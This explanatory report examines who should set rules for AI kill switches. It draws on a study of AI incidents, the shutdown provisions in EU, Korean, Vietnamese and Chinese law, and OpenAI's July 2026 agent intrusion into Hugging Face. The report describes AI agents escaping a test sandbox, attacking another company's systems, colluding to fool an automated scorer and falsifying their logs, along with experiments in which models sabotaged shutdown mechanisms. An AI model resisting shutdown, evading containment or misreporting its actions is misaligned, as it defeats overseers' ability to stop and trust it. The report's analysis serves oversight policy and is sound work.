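# Who should set the rules for AI kill switches: legislators, international bodies or industry

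## What is an AI kill switch, and what must a rule about one settle?

An AI kill switch is any means of restricting or stopping a running AI system. It is more often a setting that slows a service down, a cancelled password, or a data centre cutting the power than a red button. USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* uses the term for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action, including research into predicting what a model will do, but Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer by lawyers, limits it to technical means of preventing access. The narrower sense is easier to write into a rule, because a company can demonstrate its ability to cut off access.

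In this report, a shutdown capability is the technical and organisational ability to throttle, suspend or fully stop a system. A shutdown order is an instruction from a public authority that obliges a company to use that capability. The power to issue the order and the ability to carry it out can belong to different parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security issue such orders. Officials would have no access to developers' servers, and the company would carry out the order itself, according to the news service Anadolu Agency. The bill is not law, and was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

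### What there is to stop

An AI service runs on a model. The model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most people use frontier models as hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls and are available over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can run it beyond the developer's control.

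An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous machinery, Oren Perez (2026) points out that the model itself only produces output, which matters for any attempt to stop an agent. If someone asks the model to send an email, it outputs a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. Engineers call this program the harness, and it often runs on one firm's server while the model runs on another's.

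Perez lists six places where someone can stop a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply. The table below combines his list with the measures in the House bill and adds the training run, the long computation that produces a model.

| What someone can stop | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
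| A training run | The developer | Earlier models already in service |
| The processing of new requests ("inference") | The developer | The agent's program, and instructions the model has already issued |
| One user's access | The developer, or a business customer for its own staff | Everyone else's use, and that user's access to other models |
| One capability, such as help with hacking | The developer | All the model's other functions |
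| An agent's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) and tools | The business customer, or the user who set the agent up | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
| Computing power | The cloud provider or data centre | The same program or model on other machines |
| The whole model | The developer, for the copies it hosts | Copies in other hands |

Suppose a retailer's AI purchasing agent begins ordering stock that nobody wants. The developer can stop the model from responding, but the agent's program keeps running and orders already placed still go through. If the retailer cuts the agent's link to one supplier, the program may try a different channel. Shutting down the program's server works until someone starts it elsewhere. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators would need. None of these steps reverses a payment or recalls a message that has already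 been sent.

The program can also keep running after it loses access to its model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness of 20 to 30 lines of code can switch to a rival company's model when one supplier cuts it off. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That is true, at most, of a program nobody can find. Perez argues that programs whose location is known are conventional software, and that revoking a credential or closing an account will stop them whatever the model produces. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises business customers to give each agent its own identity, so that they can withdraw its access through their cloud provider's existing controls.

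How hard a model is to stop also depends on where it runs. A hosted model is easier to stop because the company can disconnect users from the data centre. Mondaq notes that a kill switch on a local device needs remote access and a user who does not disable it. But The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that, unlike a machine on a factory floor, hosted services are spread over many data centres, with backup systems meant to keep them running through an outage.

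### The five tasks

A rule about AI kill switches must settle who requires a shutdown capability, who specifies it, who decides when to use it, who checks that it works, and who decides when the system may restart. This five-part division is this report's own, and no statute uses it. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, instead focus on who triggers the shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

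An escalator's stop button shows the tasks in their simplest form. The law can require a button and need only specify that a single press must stop the steps. Anyone present may decide to press it, because the danger is easy to see. Staff can test it while the escalator is empty, and can restart the escalator once nobody is caught in it.

Even so, the arrangement can fail. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, but McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within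 about two minutes. Pressing it needlessly is also dangerous, because an abrupt halt can make riders fall. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its buttons for years because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

Each of the five tasks is larger for a hosted model. The first, setting the requirement, has to account for several parties. An escalator has one operator, but the developer, the cloud provider and the business customer each control part of an AI service. A duty on the developer alone does not cover the customer's program. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to use the kill switch when a company has built AI into its business software.

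A rule must specify which kinds of stop it requires. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also require officials to consider gentler steps, such as throttling computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The gentler steps exist because stopping can itself do damage. Perez draws a comparison with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt may release the gas the operators meant to contain, so the law requires trained staff to shut the plant down in sequence. For AI, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt its customers' work overnight.

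Deciding when to stop a system is harder still. A rule needs a trigger, meaning the event or evidence that justifies stopping the system, and the danger is seldom obvious to an onlooker. The trigger people fear most is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. This is hard to define in law. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover an agent that has merely drifted from its task. According to Perez, agents commonly go wrong this way, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they cross a line, even though no single step would justify a halt.

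The person who notices a problem may also be the wrong person to act. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, halted an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing that OpenAI's test agents were behind it. An impostor may also order a stop. In a case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A rule that names who may order a stop therefore needs to give both the system and its operators a way to verify who is giving the order.

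A single test is not enough to check a shutdown capability. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested ability to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. This suggests that kill switches normally go untested, though the figure comes from a vendor's own report and covers customers rather than frontier developers.

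Unlike an escalator, an AI agent may interfere with the test or with the stop. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial. In a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from realistic and harmless situations, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16 per cent. These results show that models can resist shutdown, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. An instruction to the model therefore cannot serve as the switch, and the control has to sit somewhere the agent cannot alter.

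Restarting may be the most neglected of the five, though it seems the least important. After a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, access came back in stages. Before a stopped system runs again, somebody has to decide what the company must fix, what evidence is enough, and who judges it. The House bill would let a company appeal against an order, but it sets no test for when the system may restart.

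### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, covers the same ground with four questions. What can be interrupted, at what point and at what risk ("technical affordances")? Who may interrupt it, and against whose objection ("interruption authority")? What evidence justifies a stop ("epistemic triggers")? Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop ("epistemic standing")? The last question is easy to overlook, and the five tasks don't list it separately. Anyone can see when an escalator needs to be stopped, but with a frontier model the developer knows the system, a customer sees the damage, and a government may hold intelligence that neither has. A rule therefore has to specify whose account prevails when they disagree.

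Perez argues more broadly that stopping is an institutional practice and the switch is only one component of it. The Boston death strongly supports him, because the machine kept running for twenty minutes even though the button was there, it was marked, and everyone had permission to press it. He does not conclude that engineering is secondary, since physics sets the time a train needs to stop and no rule can shorten it, though rules such as a speed limit can keep the feasible stop adequate to the hazard. By the same reasoning, a legislature cannot create a reliable stop inside an agent by declaring one, but it can decide at which points a stop must be possible and who has to provide it.

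### Three kinds of rule-maker

Legislators make binding law, whether in a national parliament, a US state or the European Union. This report groups the EU with legislators rather than international bodies because its AI Act applies directly to companies and carries fines. According to Perez, for example, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main case for legislators is that only law can compel an unwilling company to stop.

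International bodies work through agreements between states. Some are treaties, such as the framework convention on AI that the Council of Europe (which is separate from the EU) opened for signature in September 2024. Others, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are not binding. A treaty ordinarily binds governments, which then need their own laws to bind companies. The main argument for international rules is that the same model can run on machines and serve users in many countries at once, so stopping it in one country may leave it running in others.

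Industry produces both voluntary commitments and technical standards. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own conduct, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty in itself, and the company can rewrite it. A technical standard is a document from a standards body that sets out how to meet a requirement, and no company can amend it alone. Government agencies also publish voluntary guidance, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk. Some European standards, called harmonised standards, have legal weight: once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The main argument for letting industry set the rules is that the people who build and run these systems know best where a stop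 will work, and can revise their rules faster than a parliament can.

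## How have harmful AI systems been stopped so far, and by whom?

For *The Law of Stop*, Perez classified about 1,400 recorded cases of AI harm and found that in most of them, nobody stopped the system while it was doing damage. When somebody did, it was usually a company, a regulator or a court. A cutoff built into the system was the rarest means. His data end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped those agents, but for weeks it saw no reason to.

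### How Perez counted

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue modelled on aviation's accident registries and run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Each entry records an alleged harm, or a near miss, that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez took the 1,480 incidents listed in May 2026, dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and kept the other 1,400 for the study.

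Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first read the database's summary of each incident and up to eight news reports. Each then answered three questions without seeing the other's answers: Was the AI system central to the harm? What, if anything, stopped it? If nothing did, could something have? Perez settled disagreements by rules he had registered before applying them, and decided the hardest cases himself. Excluding the 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, based on the first question, left 1,213.

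An action counted as a stop only if it interrupted the harm, which excludes apologies, later patches, lawsuits and withdrawing the system once the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and bruises, and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop. A reader more interested in preventing the next injury might count the mall's decision as a success, so the high number of unstopped cases is partly due to the strict definition.

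### Who did the stopping

Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent. Of the 241 stops Perez found, 76 were private decisions, typically a developer withdrawing its own product. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, including California's suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021 and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Courts ordered 41, including a Brazilian court's 2022 halt to facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and a built-in technical cutoff worked in only 32 cases.

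Private firms, including platforms and cloud providers, therefore carried out 110 of the stops, while agencies and courts carried out 99. This gives some support for leaving the matter to industry, but the count does not separate companies that acted freely from those that expected a lawsuit or a regulator's order, so it cannot show what firms would do without the threat of legal action.

Stops were more common for systems that act on their own. They occurred in 18 per cent of incidents with ordinary tools, 23 per cent with systems that assist a human decision, and 32 per cent with agentic systems. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, as well as software agents. He cannot tell whether the rate is higher because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

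Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The public record up to May 2026 contains almost no incidents like the laboratory experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism.

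### What could have stopped the rest

Perez asked whether a stop had been available in each of the 972 unstopped incidents. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, no stop was available, but one would have been possible if the law or the technology had first changed. He found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle, though that is a generous test, since with hindsight one can imagine a device or legal power that would have halted almost anything.

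He then sorted the 632 by what was missing. In 506, a means of stopping the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. His example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions while researchers and litigants documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off posed no technical difficulty, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor any other body halted it.

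In the remaining 126 cases, someone would have had to build a way to stop the harm. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry, killing the driver, because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky. No legal order could have helped, because the car lacked the technology to detect the lorry in time.

Overall, then, legal gaps outnumber technical ones by four to one. For physical harm and for agentic systems, however, the pattern reverses.

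| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| | | |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two different ways. Perez did not register this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory. The numbers behind the last row are also small. Of its 30 technical gaps, 23 involve vehicles or robots and only six involve software agents. The row is good evidence that self-driving cars lacked a way to stop in time, but weak evidence about agents running on a company's servers.

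The table also leaves out cases where a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it. By subtraction, Perez's figures imply about 47 such cases among the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, more than the legal and technical gaps combined. Although his rules assign doubtful cases to this group, the most common failure with agentic systems seems to have been the same as at the station near Boston, where nobody pressed the escalator's working stop button.

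### How far the figures hold

The database contains only reported incidents. An operator who shuts down a faulty system before it hurts anyone seldom makes the news, so the 80 per cent figure is not the failure rate of AI shutdowns in general. The database includes near misses but does not label them consistently, so Perez could not count them.

The coding behind the totals is also uncertain. In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent did they agree on whether a stop had been feasible. Corrected for chance, the second figure is 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed the coding of five.

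Much of the disagreement was over cases in which an operator could have switched off its own system but had no duty to do so. A coder might call that stop available, or absent because nobody could compel it. The models split this way on 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, which works against his thesis. The confusion is understandable, because people disagree about policy on the same point. Whether they see an existing stop or a missing law depends on whether they trust companies to act.

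The largest doubt concerns deepfakes. Perez told both coders to treat harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap because, in his view, the main things missing were a duty to remove it and a remedy that works across borders. He tested part of this choice and found that the legal share would fall from 80 to 68 per cent if the 78 cases where the rule settled a disagreement between the coders counted as technical gaps.

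But the coders had also applied the rule themselves, and both cite it in their reasoning for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Counting all 249 as technical would leave 257 legal gaps against 375 technical ones. That assumption is extreme, since a removal order can limit the spread of a deepfake even if no filter reliably catches it beforehand, but it shows that the four-to-one ratio depends on how a legal gap is defined. The 83 per cent legal share among cases on which the coders agreed does not make the ratio more reliable, because both were following the same rule. The finding that institutions do most of the stopping does not depend on that definition and is much more reliable.

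### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's live systems. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

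Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system that uses language models to pick real threats out of routine security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but still did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they used.

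To investigate the attack, Hugging Face's staff had to feed real attack commands to a language model. They first tried other companies' hosted frontier models, but safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers blocked the requests. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Open-weight models are the hardest to recall, but this one helped to contain an attack. A rule that makes developers disable hacking capabilities would need some exception for defenders.

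Hugging Face's response was only one reason the attack ended. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that many of the agents' runs had simply finished by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. The remaining agents were finding little of use, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hugging Face could not stop the tests themselves by closing its systems, and agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

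### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lets readers compare what each company knew at the time. The dates of the intrusion come from Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to an ExploitGym run. They advise that it need not stop. |
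| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
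| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

The attack on Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI seven days after the last recorded action and four days after the public disclosure. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and was told that they already had been.

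The earlier events are more troubling. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. By 27 June, its staff knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages without permission. Stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the attack, because a different run later reached Hugging Face. But a week later OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, and it resumed testing after two days. Agents reached the internet again within about a day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped what the agents' messages meant, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

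In Perez's terms, OpenAI had a stop available and did not use it. It owned the models, the servers and the test, so it needed nobody's permission to stop. It seems to have lacked an agreed trigger and a named person to act on it, because after the incident it promised to set thresholds based on severity and to state clearly who may pause an activity and who may approve its return.

### What the outside investigators could see

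Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had inferred instead that they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Many had received problems that could not be solved as instructed. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway. A passage quoted in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* shows that at least one agent declined to take part.

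The investigators found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records they examined had falsified part of them. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious trial, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. Still, these cases mean that an agent's own log is not sufficient evidence that a shutdown worked.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI without pay, and they praise the company for letting them in so early. It gave them more than a thousand transcripts but could redact any non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its handling of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under study as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the formal start at 26 June, but almost all their data came from 7 July or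 later. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. The model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

As a result, OpenAI's account is the only source for the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which matter most for a rule about shutdown. It is also the only evidence that the safeguards on the company's public products would have caught the agents' behaviour.

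### What follows for the choice of rule-maker

The legal gaps Perez identified support the main argument for legislators, which is that an unwilling company will stop only if the law compels it. He found binding requirements to stop in only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies he surveyed. The deepfake cases also support a role for international bodies, because a removal order in one country leaves copies online in another. The technical gaps he identified are harder for a legislature to fill, because a statute can require that a robot be able to stop in time, but engineers have to work out how.

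The Hugging Face incident fits neither category, and it complicates the case for a government power to order shutdowns. Until 20 July, an official with that power would not have known whom to give the order to. Hugging Face did not know either, and the only company that could have found out had not made the connection. Requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour in testing to an outside body might have achieved more, since OpenAI had something to report from 27 June. Even then, the system would not necessarily have been stopped, because an official reading the same alert could have judged it the same way the on-call staff did.

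The incident is better evidence on who should decide when testing restarts. After the compromise in early July, OpenAI decided on its own that it was safe to resume testing, and it was proved wrong almost immediately. An outside reviewer might also have missed the danger, but would not have had a test schedule to keep.

It also matters who can investigate after an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data, for example to see how often similar behaviour occurred during training. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* compares OpenAI's terms unfavourably with the access of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The commenter argues that if companies will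 not grant such access voluntarily, legislators should consider compelling them to do so after a sufficiently severe incident. OpenAI invited investigators in, but a company that sets the terms of an investigation can exclude its own decisions from it.

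## What do the laws in force require?

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system, and the best-known requirement, the European Union's "stop button", does not apply until December 2027. Perez's survey covers forty laws, standards and company policies, of which seven are binding. Only three of the seven provide for intervening in a system while it is running: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four, from California, Korea and China, provide only for halting a service or one customer's use of it.

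### What counts as a stop requirement

Perez counts a provision if it lets somebody order the interruption of a system or service, or requires somebody to carry out an interruption or make one possible. Suspending a single user does not count, because the system keeps running for everyone else. An order to end a violation counts if the company might have to withdraw its service to comply. He includes laws that have passed but do not yet apply, and leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, on older activities that now involve AI.

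The figure of seven out of forty understates how much the law requires. Eleven of the forty are voluntary, including company policies and the OECD's principles, so they could not contain a binding requirement. Another thirteen are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they all deal with the same problem, a distressed user talking to a machine. Without those two groups, the figure is seven out of sixteen.

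However, two of the seven laws are weak examples, and a stricter reader would count only five. If a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, California's AI Transparency Act requires the provider to revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the customer must stop using the system. This does stop that customer's use, but it enforces labelling and leaves every other customer's copy running. Korea's newer AI law qualifies because a minister may order a company to end a breach of its safety duties. Texas law also allows an injunction against further violations, but Perez leaves it out because he treats the injunction as a general remedy, whereas the Korean order enforces safety duties on the company that provides the AI.

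The list is also probably incomplete, as Perez acknowledges. It omits Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, so the count doesn't show whether Montana requires operators to keep a way to disable AI in critical infrastructure.

### The EU AI Act

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the AI Act has a hybrid system of enforcement. National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, while the Commission has its own powers over general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. The Act also distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool.

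| Provision | Who acts | What they can or must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The provider supplies the means, and the deployer's staff use it | Intervene in or interrupt a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Suspend its own use of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Articles 79 to 83 | National market surveillance authorities | Require correction, withdrawal or recall of a system | August 2026 |
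| Article 93 | The European Commission | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | The company that signed the code | Withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall its own model | Voluntary, since July 2025 |

**The stop button.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider builds oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", and may leave others for the deployer to carry out. This official wording is looser than Perez's reading, which is that high-risk systems must be capable of interruption.

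A provider can therefore argue that a particular system needs no button. For example, the overseers of software that ranks job applications overnight can ignore the ranking in the morning, and the same article separately requires that they be able to disregard or reverse a system's output. The argument would be much weaker for a system that controls machinery. Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority has the power to press the button.

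**The duty to suspend.** The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system, and to suspend its use if the deployer has reason to think that using it according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor, and the national authority. For serious incidents, a separate sentence requires immediate notice to the same parties but does not mention suspension.

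This gives the decision to the party closest to the damage, but Perez doubts that the deployer will know enough to make it. The provider writes the instructions, and the deployer usually cannot inspect the model. He contrasts deployers with airlines, which do not build their aircraft either but have their own engineers and flight data to challenge the manufacturer. The suspension also covers only the deployer's own use. If one hospital suspends a diagnostic tool, others can keep using it until they, the provider or an authority acts.

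**The postponement.** Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and a year later to those built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the first of those dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

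The legislators mainly cited delays in the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and in setting up the national bodies meant to assess compliance. The same regulation also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the grounds for classing a system as high-risk. A system now meets that definition only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify, even inside a regulated product. Some systems will therefore not be subject to the stop-button rule at all.

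**National authorities.** The start date for the powers in Articles 79 to 83 did not change. *Article 79*, an annotated copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives it as 2 August 2026. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most fifteen working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority restricts, withdraws or recalls it. These steps suit a faulty product better than a runaway agent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for five days in July, so the attack would have ended before the maximum time for a correction ran out.

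Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and lets the authority require "all appropriate measures" to remove the danger. Those measures may apply in only one country, because the Commission can only rule on that country's measure and propose others. If a country restricts a non-compliant system and the measure proves justified, every member state must restrict it too. Article 83 covers paperwork problems, such as a missing conformity mark or missing technical documentation. If the company does not correct the problem, the authority must restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled.

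Perez's survey points out that the Act's definition of recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system. These powers therefore extend beyond sales, although they appear to concern only sales and the survey classifies them that way. A national authority cannot press the stop button itself, but it can order the operator to disable the system, which may have the same effect if the system is hosted.

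For now, authorities have less to enforce, because the high-risk duties do not apply until 2027 and most of the paperwork in Article 83 belongs to those duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Act's outright prohibitions already apply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. So in December 2026 a national authority has a stronger case against a "nudification" app than against an unreliable medical device.

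**The Commission and general-purpose models.** The Commission's power is the most important for frontier developers. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Omnibus did not change this power's start date of 2 August 2026, so the Commission can already use it.

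Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", so on its face the harsher measure has the looser condition. Before requesting either, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. This could work well for a danger that develops over months, but Article 93 has no faster procedure or deadline for emergencies.

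Another limit is that restriction, withdrawal and recall make sense only for a released model, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the July incident ran on an unreleased research model. Even if the Commission had known about the tests, those measures would have suited the case poorly.

Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2, as Perez describes it, a signatory that does not find a model's systemic risks acceptable will keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. The company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable. The code names loss of control as one of these risks and mentions resistance to changes in a model's goals as a possible source, so it comes closer to the fear behind the phrase "kill switch" than the Act's high-risk rules do. Signing has some legal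 effect, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea and Vietnam give public authorities a direct power to demand that someone stop a running system, which the EU does not. China's powers concern services and the content they produce. The table follows the texts that Perez reproduces. The Vietnamese and Chinese versions are unofficial translations, so their exact wording may not be reliable.

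| Law | Trigger | Who may act | What stops | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | The technology and the service | None in the shutdown provisions themselves |
| Korea, AI Framework Act, Article 40 | A breach of safety duties, found by investigation | The Minister of Science and ICT | The violation, which may mean the service | Administrative fine |
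| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | A serious incident | The developer and provider must act; the state agency may require it | The system | None in Article 12 |
| China, generative AI measures (2023), Articles 14 and 21 | Illegal content; for regulators, a serious violation or a refusal to correct one | The provider; the regulator | The content; the service | Warning, public criticism and a correction order, then suspension |
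| China, human-like AI measures (2026), Articles 24 and 30 | A major security threat; for regulators, a serious violation or a refusal to correct one | The provider; the regulator | The service | Fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if harm to life or health results |

Korea's Article 60 dates from 2020, before the current generation of chatbots, and has the clearest emergency trigger of the laws in the table. An official can request an "emergency shutdown" without first proving a violation, and the person who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. The article also covers people who develop or use the technology, so it is not limited to products on the market.

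But the law does not require anyone to build the shutdown function. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish what it should involve and recommend it. A company that had not followed the recommendation could receive a valid request, have no quick way to obey, and might well call that good cause for not complying. Perez objects that the power belongs to every central agency, with no dedicated organisation to support it, and doubts that it could meet a real emergency.

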